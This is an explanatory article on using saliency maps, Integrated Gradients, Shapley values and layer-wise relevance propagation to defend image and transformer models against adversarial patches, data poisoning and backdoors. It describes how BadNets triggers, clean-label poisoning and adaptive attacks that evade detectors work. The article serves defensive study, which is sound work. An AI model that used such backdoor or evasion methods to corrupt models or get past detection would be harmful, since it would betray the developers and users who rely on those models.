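# Saliency Maps and Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation as Tools for Defending Models Against Adversarial and Poisoning Attacks

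## Which attacks are at issue, and what could explanations add to a defence?

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to one of a machine-learning model's predictions. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels, and the scores can be drawn over the image as a heatmap. Two well-known examples are the saliency map, computed from the gradient of a class score, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score among the pixels by passing it back through the network layer by layer. Researchers developed these methods to explain predictions, but some have since tried to use them to detect doctored inputs or tampered training data. Whether this can work depends a good deal on what the attacker can change.

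### Classifiers, scores and gradients

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed number of classes. For example, a neural network in a car might sort camera images of road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The input $x$ is a list of pixel values. The network uses $x$ to compute one score per class, $f_1(x), f_2(x)$ and so on, often scaled to behave like probabilities. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L$, a number that grows as the scores depart from the correct labels.

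The gradient of the score for class $k$ with respect to the input is a list with one entry per pixel:

$$\nabla_x f_k(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_d}\right)$$

Each entry gives the rate at which the score rises or falls when one pixel changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Plotting the entries over the photograph produces a saliency map.

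Attackers want nearly the same information that heatmaps provide. In the fast gradient sign method, an early attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. Anyone with enough access to do this can also compute the model's heatmaps, which is a problem for a defence that relies on them.

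### One stop sign, four attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an adversarial example as a test input modified to make a deployed model err. In the classic case, the modification is too small for a person to notice. For example, an attacker who can alter an image on its way from the camera to the network might shift each pixel slightly, so that a person still sees a stop sign but the network gives its highest score to "speed limit". The attack is targeted if the attacker chose that class in advance and untargeted if any wrong class would do. The attacker controls only the input at the moment of use and has not tampered with the network or its training data.

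Changes that small may not register on a real camera, so attacks on physical objects tend to use something visible. An adversarial patch is a visible, localised change to an input that causes a chosen error. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used a few black and white stickers to make a classifier read a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". They searched for a change that pushed the average prediction towards the target class across photographs of the sign taken at many distances and angles and in varied light. They confined the change to a graffiti-shaped mask on the sign's surface and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The stickers fooled their classifier in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. In this kind of attack, the attacker controls part of the scene and needs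 no access to the camera or the software.

Those stickers were made for one sign, but Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimised a patch over random images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it works in almost any scene. A network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence, but as "toaster" with 99% confidence once a printed sticker of the patch was placed beside the fruit. They argue that because a photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, a network has to learn to pick out the most salient object, and the patch is more salient than any real one. If that is right, a heatmap should highlight the patch.

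Commercial cars have proved harder to attack than laboratory classifiers. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks meant to make a car miss a sign altogether on four models from leading US brands. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, although an attack succeeded every time against certain functions. One likely reason for the low rate is that these cars remember a detected sign until they have passed it, so a hiding attack has to work at every moment when detection is possible. The stop sign is still a convenient example, but laboratory success rates do not reliably indicate the danger on the road.

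Data poisoning happens earlier. The attacker tampers with training data to change what the trained model does, and may never touch the deployed system. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) note in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that developers harvest training data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, so an outsider can leave corrupted samples online for a bot to collect. A crude attack would be to upload stop signs labelled "speed limit", but anyone checking the labels would catch it. In a "clean-label" attack, the labels are correct. To make the network misread the stop sign at one particular junction, for example, the attacker very slightly alters correctly labelled speed-limit photographs so that the network's internal representation of each moves close to its representation of that stop sign. After training on them, the network is likely to put that whole region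 of its representation space, including the stop sign, in the speed-limit class. The photograph of the stop sign is unaltered, so it contains no foreign object for a heatmap to highlight.

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule that makes a model produce an attacker's chosen output when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a traffic-sign detector and a set of 8,612 images. They pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto copies of stop signs from the training set, relabelled the copies as speed-limit signs and trained the network on the mixture. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on unaltered data. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the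 network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Both this backdoor attack and the patch attack end with a sticker on a stop sign. The patch exploits weaknesses in a network whose training wasn't tampered with, so the attacker has to compute its pattern. In a backdoor attack, the attacker has trained the network to respond to the trigger and can choose almost any pattern, including one far less conspicuous than a patch. However, the attacker must be able to interfere with training as well as get access to the sign later.

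Backdoor attackers differ in how much control they have over training. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) distinguishes full control, where the attacker is the contractor who trains the model, from partial control, where the attacker can only add samples to the data and perhaps mislabel them. Partial control can be enough. In one face-recognition experiment covered in the overview, the trigger was a pair of black-framed glasses, and the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time even though poisoned pictures made up only about one in ten thousand training samples. Other attackers have used a slight warping of the whole image as the trigger, which a person would hardly notice and which has no single location for a heatmap to mark.

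Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the system, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, they can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. A threat model specifies what the attacker controls, knows and wants, and a claim that a defence works means little without one.

### How to measure a defence

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output. For a backdoor, testers compute it on triggered images from every class except the target class, because the model should assign target-class images to that class even without the trigger. A good defence brings the attack success rate close to zero and leaves clean accuracy nearly unchanged.

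Where the defence is a detector, it also has a false positive rate, the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly flags. Because attacks are rare, even a rate that looks low can mean that most alarms are false. A detector with a rate of 5% would raise about fifty false alarms over a thousand ordinary signs, and may well encounter no attacks in that time. A detector in a car also has to be fast.

Good results on all these measures can still mislead if the test attack was designed without the defence in mind. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, and the field's history is largely one of defences that failed once someone tried such an attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts the main episodes. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detectors of adversarial examples. Of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference,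 seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which deny the attacker a usable gradient without removing the underlying errors. Attackers got round these defences by substituting an approximate gradient. A later team broke thirteen more defences, published between 2018 and 2020.

Defences against patches have done somewhat better, but still not well. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares several of them and concludes that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing methods. These attacks easily defeated a defence called SAC, though another, PAD, held up. The more robust defences tended either to use randomness, which makes an attack harder to optimise, or to suppress properties common to patches in general.

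To defeat a defence based on heatmaps, an adaptive attacker must find an input that fools the classifier and also produces an ordinary-looking heatmap. A test that leaves out this attacker shows only that the defence stops attackers who do not know about it. Passing a test that includes the adaptive attacker doesn't prove the defence is secure, since a better attack may exist, but it is usually the strongest evidence that experiments provide.

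### The defences that already exist

Any use of heatmaps has to compete with older methods, above all adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples generated during the training itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form. For a training set of $n$ images it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in \mathcal{S}}\; L(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i;\, \theta)$$

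For an image $x_i$ with correct label $y_i$, the inner maximisation finds the change $\delta_i$ that raises the loss most, within a set $\mathcal{S}$ of changes that the attacker may make. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters to reduce the average of these worst-case losses over the training set. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps along the sign of the gradient and moves the image back into the permitted set after each step. In 2017, under the strongest attacks they tried, their best models kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

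How well adversarial training protects a model depends heavily on $\mathcal{S}$. This set usually contains all changes that shift no pixel by more than a small amount, so it excludes a sticker, which changes a few pixels a great deal. Brown and colleagues designed their patch partly to make this point. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023) report in their survey, *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, that adversarial training does not reliably stop backdoors that enter through poisoned data either. The training also takes a lot of computation and tends to lower accuracy on clean inputs.

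The other main families are quick to describe:

- Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer, which gives a provable guarantee against sufficiently small changes.
- Formal verification proves mathematically that no permitted change can alter the output, at a computational cost that rises steeply with the size of the network.
- Input filtering tries to reject or clean suspicious inputs before the model classifies them.
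- Data sanitisation removes suspicious samples before training, and works less well when the poison is sparse or stealthy.
- Trigger reconstruction searches for the pattern that most reliably pushes a model into one class, on the theory that such a pattern is probably a planted trigger.
- Model inspection examines a finished model for signs of tampering, after which the defender can discard it or try to repair it by pruning or further training.

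Heatmaps have already been used for the last of these, model inspection. Vassilev and colleagues list NeuronInspect, which looks for differences between the explanations of clean and backdoored models, as an early example.

### What a heatmap could add

Clean accuracy measures how often a network is right on clean inputs, so it doesn't show how the network reached its answers. Gu and colleagues stress that testing on clean images cannot expose their backdoor. When they used a flower as the trigger instead of the yellow square, the backdoored network even scored slightly higher on ordinary signs than the network without the backdoor, 90.2% against 90.0%.

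A network can end up in a similar state without an attacker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes "natural Trojans" that models acquire from shortcuts in ordinary data, such as an association between cows and grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit these much like planted ones. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack. The yellow square and the grass are both wrong cues, meaning input features that predict the label in the training data but have no proper bearing on it. Wrong cues are also called spurious features, shortcuts or Clever Hans features, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was relying on its questioner's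 body language.

This is where heatmaps look promising. If the scores for a "speed limit" prediction pile up on a yellow square and not on the red octagon around it, the defender has learned something that no accuracy figure would have revealed. Several uses follow from this:

- finding wrong cues, by looking through the heatmaps of many predictions for features that ought not to matter;
- repairing a trained model so that it stops using a wrong cue, or training a model from the start with a penalty on undesirable explanations;
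- flagging inputs at the time of use, when the heatmap looks unlike those of ordinary inputs;
- removing triggers and patches, by covering or repainting the region with the highest scores before classifying the image again;
- vetting models and data, by checking a bought-in model for a backdoor or a training set for poisoned samples.

A company that buys a finished model can check the model and its inputs, but only someone who holds the training data can clean that data. Checking the model is particularly difficult because the buyer normally has no picture containing the trigger. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their sign detector that became active only when the trigger was present, while the other neurons behaved as usual. Heatmaps of clean stop signs from such a network could therefore look normal.

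All five uses also assume that heatmaps are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model used to make its prediction. An unfaithful method could highlight the octagon even when the yellow square determined the prediction.

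## How do attribution methods compute a heatmap?

The meaning of a bright spot on a heatmap depends on the attribution method. Some methods highlight pixels where a small change would sharply change the class score. Others highlight regions whose removal would lower the score, or divide the score among the pixels and highlight those that get a large share. These quantities often differ for the same network and image. Some methods also need white-box access to the model, while others work in a black-box setting.

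The differences are easiest to follow in a network small enough to work out by hand. It uses the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(0,t)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Most image classifiers contain many such steps. The network has two inputs and two hidden units, and its output is the sum of the hidden units:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad f=h_1+h_2$$

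For the input $(2,1)$, $h_1$ is 3, $h_2$ is 1 and the output is 4. An attribution method scores each input value by how much it influenced that output.

### Gradient and gradient times input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, derived the saliency map from the case of a linear classifier. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

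$$f_k(x)\approx f_k(x_0)+\nabla_x f_k(x_0)^{\top}(x-x_0)$$

The entries of the gradient therefore act as the weights. Backpropagation, which also provides the gradients used in training, computes all of them in a single pass from the output back to the input. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value across a pixel's three colour channels. This discards the sign, so a bright pixel in their maps may count for or against the class.

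In the small network, both hidden units are active near $(2,1)$, so the output there is $(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)=2x_1$ and the gradient is $(2,0)$. The second component is zero because raising $x_2$ raises $h_1$ and lowers $h_2$ by the same amount.

The gradient measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. A network can have the same gradient at an image it scores very highly and at one it scores near zero. One common remedy is to multiply each entry by the input value:

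$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains this product as a first-order estimate of how much the input changes the output relative to an input of zero. In the small network, the product is $(4,0)$, and its entries sum to the whole output.

Gradient times input has a built-in baseline of zero. Zero means black if the network takes raw pixel values, or the average colour if the average training image is subtracted first. Any pixel whose value is exactly zero gets a score of zero, so a black sticker could disappear from the heatmap of a raw-pixel network even if the sticker determined the prediction.

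The scores can also jump when the input changes only slightly. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider a single unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$, where $-10$ is the bias, a constant that the network adds to a weighted sum. Just below $x=10$, the input scores zero. Just above it, the input scores slightly more than 10 and the bias scores $-10$, although the output is still close to zero.

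### Integrated Gradients

A gradient can be zero for an input that plainly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, yet with $x=0$ the output would have been 0. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

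$$R_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a black baseline, this means fading the photograph in from black and recording the gradient along the way. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually suffice, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. The scores should add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness, so if the total is off, the user should use more points. In the small network, the gradient is $(2,0)$ all along the line from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$, so Integrated Gradients also gives $(4,0)$.

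The user has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that scores near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image for object recognition. They warn that a near-zero score isn't enough, because an adversarial example can have one too, and using it as the baseline would leave traces of its perturbation in the heatmap. With a black baseline, as with gradient times input, the black parts of a sticker get no score.

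The main argument for Integrated Gradients is that it satisfies a set of axioms. Besides completeness, these include implementation invariance, which requires the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function. Among methods that accumulate gradients along a single path from the baseline to the input, Integrated Gradients is also the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that several different sets of axioms single out the same method, but that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms are a good reason to prefer Integrated Gradients to closely related methods, but they don't show that its heatmap is the one a defender wants.

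### Grad-CAM

Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, slide small filters over a picture. Each filter yields a feature map, a grid that records where the filter's pattern occurs. In later layers the patterns can be as complex as a dog's face. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass at one of these layers, usually the last, instead of going all the way to the pixels. They average the gradient of the class score over each feature map $A^k$ to get a weight, and then add up the maps using those weights:

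$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a map. The final ReLU removes evidence against the class.

On two of the networks tested, Grad-CAM produces a 14 by 14 grid and stretches it over the image. If the image is 224 pixels wide, each cell is 16 pixels wide, so Grad-CAM can show roughly where a small trigger is but not its outline. But its heatmaps depend strongly on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog", while some older pixel-level methods gave almost the same heatmap for both. It also located objects more accurately than the plain gradient, with an error of 56.5% against 61.1% on the same network.

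Grad-CAM needs the model's weights and a suitable convolutional layer, but no baseline. It is still widely used. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it by default in a defence that trains a network on its own heatmaps.

### Occlusion and Shapley values

The most direct way to find out whether a region matters is to cover it. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In effect, the score of a region $P$ is

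$$R_P=f(x)-f(x\text{ with }P\text{ covered})$$

Covering the dog's face in a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball sharply reduced the network's probability for "Pomeranian" and changed its top answer to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the prediction depended most on a wheel. Strong activity inside a network is therefore a poor guide to what determined its answer.

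Occlusion works on any model that accepts queries. It requires one query per position, or several hundred for a fine heatmap, and the user must choose the size and colour of the cover. In the small network, replacing $x_1$ with zero lowers the output from 4 to 1, and replacing $x_2$ with zero leaves it at 4. Occlusion therefore gives the scores $(3,0)$, which don't add up to the output.

Covering one part at a time can miss effects that depend on combinations. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by averaging over all combinations. Let $F$ be the set of $M$ features and $f(S)$ the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The score of feature $i$ is

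$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

This is the average amount feature $i$ adds to the output when the features are added in random order. In the small network, where setting an input to zero makes it absent, $x_1$ adds 4 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, for an average of 3.5. The other input adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, for an average of 0.5.

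Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, absent features must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. The proof assumes that "absent" has already been defined.

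Neural networks usually can't take an input with pieces missing, so the user has to fill the gaps. Lundberg and Lee define $f(S)$ as the model's expected output given the known features $S$. They approximate this by drawing the missing values from other data as if features were independent, or by inserting averages. Sundararajan and colleagues worry that such mixed inputs may be unlike anything the network saw in training, which could distort the scores. Covering part of an image with a grey square raises the same concern.

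The other difficulty is that computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of features. Twenty image regions have about a million subsets, and the calculation is infeasible for the 10,000 pixels of a 100 by 100 image. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP therefore evaluates a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. They chose the weights so that the regression coefficients are exactly the Shapley values when all subsets are included. Users commonly group pixels into regions before applying the method.

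Shapley values and Integrated Gradients share many desirable properties but can produce different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, where the output is 1, with zero as the baseline. Integrated Gradients attributes the entire output to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input along the whole path from the baseline. Shapley values attribute half to each input because neither can raise the minimum above zero without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

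### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, use the name relevance for the score that LRP passes back through the network. The output unit begins with relevance $f(x)$, and the total should stay the same at every layer:

$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_j R_j^{(l+1)}=\sum_i R_i^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

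The conservation property requires the inputs' shares to add up to the model's score. Many different rules satisfy it, including some bad ones. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule for a linear classifier that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. These shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign, so no pixel can count against the prediction.

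For a better rule, let $a_i$ be the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to unit $j$ in the next layer. During prediction, unit $i$ sends $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$ to unit $j$, which adds up everything it receives, plus its bias, to get $z_j=\sum_i z_{ij}+b_j$. The basic rule returns relevance in the same proportions:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

The bias receives its own share of the relevance, $b_j/z_j$, so the relevance of the inputs can sum to less than the output. Some users treat the bias as an extra input and count its share as conserved. Others redistribute that share among the real inputs.

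In the small network, $h_1$ gets relevance 3 and $h_2$ gets 1. The unit $h_1$ received 2 from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$, so it passes back relevance 2 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. The unit $h_2$ received 2 and $-1$, so it passes back 2 and $-1$. The relevance totals for $(x_1,x_2)$ are $(4,0)$, the same as for gradient times input.

Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016 that the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) reduces to gradient times input in ReLU networks, provided that the denominators include the biases. Suppose the relevance of each unit $j$ in some layer equals its activation times the gradient $g_j$ of the output with respect to that activation. If unit $j$ is active, its activation equals its pre-activation $z_j$, which cancels the denominator in the rule. Unit $i$ in the layer below, with activation $a_i$ and weights $w_{ij}$, therefore receives $a_i\sum_j w_{ij}g_j$,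 which is again its activation times its gradient. Inactive units have no relevance to pass on. Since the relation holds at the output, it holds at every layer down to the input.

Practitioners therefore tend to use modified rules. When the contributions to a unit nearly cancel, $z_j$ is close to zero and the basic rule can return enormous positive and negative amounts. The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$:

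$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The added term absorbs some relevance. With $\varepsilon=1$, which is far too large for such a small network, the example gives relevances of $(2,\,0.2)$, so 1.8 of the original 4 is lost.

Bach and colleagues also propose handling positive and negative contributions separately. Writing $z^+$ for the positive parts and $z^-$ for the negative parts, they set

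$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+}+\beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, this becomes the positive-only rule. In the example, $h_1$ still returns 2 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. But $h_2$ received its only positive contribution from $x_1$, so it returns its whole relevance of 1 to $x_1$. The totals are now $(3,1)$.

The heatmap changed from $(4,0)$ to $(3,1)$ only because the rule changed; the network, input and output are the same. The first heatmap shows the net effect of $x_2$, which is zero. The second includes the positive contribution of $x_2$ to $h_1$ but leaves out its negative contribution to $h_2$. A reader of the second heatmap would conclude that the network used $x_2$ as evidence for the class, while the first suggests that the network didn't need $x_2$.

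Users of LRP often apply different rules to different layers of a network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to images of tissue, uses the epsilon rule for the final classification layer and the rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately for the convolutional layers. The resulting heatmaps show evidence for a class in red and evidence against it in blue. Readers need to know the rule for each layer to interpret or reproduce such a heatmap.

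Sundararajan and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which is that LRP can violate implementation invariance. The small network illustrates this. The following network gives the same output as the first one for every possible input:

$$f=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

At $(2,1)$ only the first of its hidden units is active, and the positive-only rule now gives $(4,0)$ instead of $(3,1)$. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this undesirable because training might produce either version for reasons unrelated to the task. Someone inspecting a network for a backdoor may accept some dependence on the internals, since they want to examine the hidden units too. This dependence is harder to justify in a heatmap meant to show which pixels the prediction depended on.

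### When either input would have been enough

A second small network exposes a weakness that several methods share. Shrikumar and colleagues used essentially this example in their 2017 paper:

$$f=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$$

The output is 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. At $(1,1)$, either input alone would have been enough.

The hidden unit is inactive there because $1-1-1$ is negative, so the gradient and gradient times input are zero for both inputs. Occlusion also gives zero, because removing either input alone leaves the output at 1. In basic LRP, the output unit receives 0 from the hidden unit and 1 from its own bias, so the whole score is assigned to the bias and none to the inputs.

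Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from $(0,0)$. On the path to $(1,1)$, the gradient for each input is 1 during the first half and 0 during the second, so each input gets one half. Shapley values give the same result, because each input adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. LRP can also give one half each if the user splits the biases' shares equally among the units below. The treatment of biases can therefore determine whether the inputs appear in the heatmap at all.

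A backdoor trigger and a real object can be redundant in this way. Suppose a yellow square makes a network answer "speed limit", and someone sticks the square on a real speed-limit sign. Either one is enough to produce that answer, so the score may stay high when only one of them is covered. Occlusion, the gradient and basic LRP could therefore all give the trigger little or no score even though the backdoor is present. The effect may be weaker in a real network, but a low score for the square would still be weak evidence that the model is clean.

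On a stop sign, the trigger square is the main evidence for "speed limit", so covering it should lower the "speed limit" score. Heatmaps are therefore more likely to reveal a trigger when it switches the model from the correct answer to a wrong one than when it supports the correct answer.

| Method | What it needs | Typical work per heatmap | First network at (2, 1) | Second network at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
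| Gradient | Weights | One backward pass | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | Weights; zero is the implied baseline | One backward pass | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | Weights and a baseline | 20 to 300 gradients | (4, 0) | (½, ½) |
| Grad-CAM | Weights and a convolutional layer | Part of a backward pass | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Occlusion | Queries and a filler for covered parts | One query per position | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
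| Shapley values | Queries and a filler or background data | Many queries, usually a sample of subsets | (3.5, 0.5) | (½, ½) |
| LRP, basic rule | Weights and activations | One backward pass | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| LRP, positive-only rule | Weights and activations | One backward pass | (3, 1) | (0, 0) |

### LRP for transformers

Bach and colleagues designed their rules for units that add up weighted inputs. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image models, also contain other kinds of steps. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. In an attention layer, each token gathers information from other tokens. The network computes a table of attention weights $A$ with the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one, and multiplies $A$ by a table of values $V$ to get the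 layer's output $O$. Both $A$ and $V$ depend on the input, unlike the fixed weights in an ordinary layer. Normalisation layers, which rescale the activations, further complicate applying the rules.

A heatmap of the attention weights themselves isn't specific to a class and leaves out everything that happens in the rest of the network. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and normalisation as the main reasons simpler gradient-based explanations were unreliable. It adapted LRP to treat the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants, so that no relevance flows through their calculation. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also left out the relevance that should pass through the feed-forward blocks between the attention layers.

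Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out a rule for each type of step:

- Linear layers use the epsilon rule. An activation function with one input and one output passes its relevance straight through.
- In the product of $A$ and $V$, each term $A_{ji}V_{ip}$ has two factors, and each factor gets half of the term's relevance. The attention weight $A_{ji}$ therefore gets $\sum_p A_{ji}V_{ip}R_{jp}/(2O_{jp}+\varepsilon)$.
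- For a softmax with inputs $x_i$, outputs $s_i$ and relevance $R_i$ arriving from above, the input gets $x_i\big(R_i-s_i\sum_j R_j\big)$.
- Normalisation passes relevance straight through. A linear approximation at the current input would lose about 99% of it to the bias term under common settings.

The softmax rule deliberately gives up strict conservation among the inputs. A softmax over $N$ items outputs $1/N$ for each even when all its inputs are zero, so part of the output doesn't come from the inputs. The rule attributes that part to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues found that most earlier attempts to enforce conservation at this step could make the scores numerically unstable.

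For image transformers, they also use the gamma rule, which reduces noise by giving extra weight to positive contributions. In its usual form, the rule adds $\gamma$ times the positive part of each weight to that weight before sharing out the relevance. With $\gamma=0$ it is the same as the basic rule, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the positive-only rule. With $\gamma=1$, the relevance scores for the first small network are about $(3.33,\,0.67)$, between the two earlier results.

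To compare methods, Achtibat and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring parts of an input first, then repeated the test with the lowest-scoring parts first. A wider gap between the two curves of the model's output means the scores ranked the parts better. This is one of several tests of faithfulness, and it is imperfect because it feeds the model unnatural inputs. On an image transformer, AttnLRP scored 6.19, compared with 4.71 for KernelSHAP, 1.54 for Integrated Gradients, 0.80 for gradient times input and 0.01 for random scores. However, the 2022 method rose from 2.53 to 6.06 when they added the gamma rule, so the new attention rules account for very little of AttnLRP's advantage on images.

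The attention rules made a bigger difference in language models. When LLaMA 2-7b predicted the next word in Wikipedia text, AttnLRP reached 10.93. The second-best method, which combined attention weights with gradients, reached 9.79, and the 2022 method reached 7.85. A method that used only attention weights had a value of $-3.49$, worse than random scores.

AttnLRP also takes less compute than suppressing one token at a time, which requires a separate run of the model for every token. AttnLRP needs about one backward pass whatever the length of the text, and that pass also gives a relevance score to every hidden neuron. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores on Phi-1.5, a small language model that completes "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and found a neuron that responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron, associated with sweets,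 the model placed ice bears in a candy store. They demonstrated this on a few prompts, but a defender would want to do much the same with neurons that respond to a trigger.

Later work has made LRP easier to apply. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a version of AttnLRP that has the form of gradient times input, except that the backward pass uses altered gradients at the activation, attention and normalisation steps:

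$$R(x)=x\odot\widetilde{\nabla}_x f(x)$$

Here $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication, and the tilde marks the altered gradient. An ordinary machine-learning library can compute this in one backward pass. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) takes a more general approach, DynamicLRP. Machine-learning libraries already record every elementary operation in a prediction to compute gradients, and DynamicLRP sends relevance back through that record. The user therefore needs rules for the operations rather than a new implementation for each architecture.

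A 2025 paper, *Revisiting LRP*, observes that earlier versions of LRP for transformers assigned no relevance to the positional encoding, the separate signal that gives a transformer information about the order of its tokens. This breaks conservation and leaves out whatever part of a prediction depended on a token's position rather than its identity.

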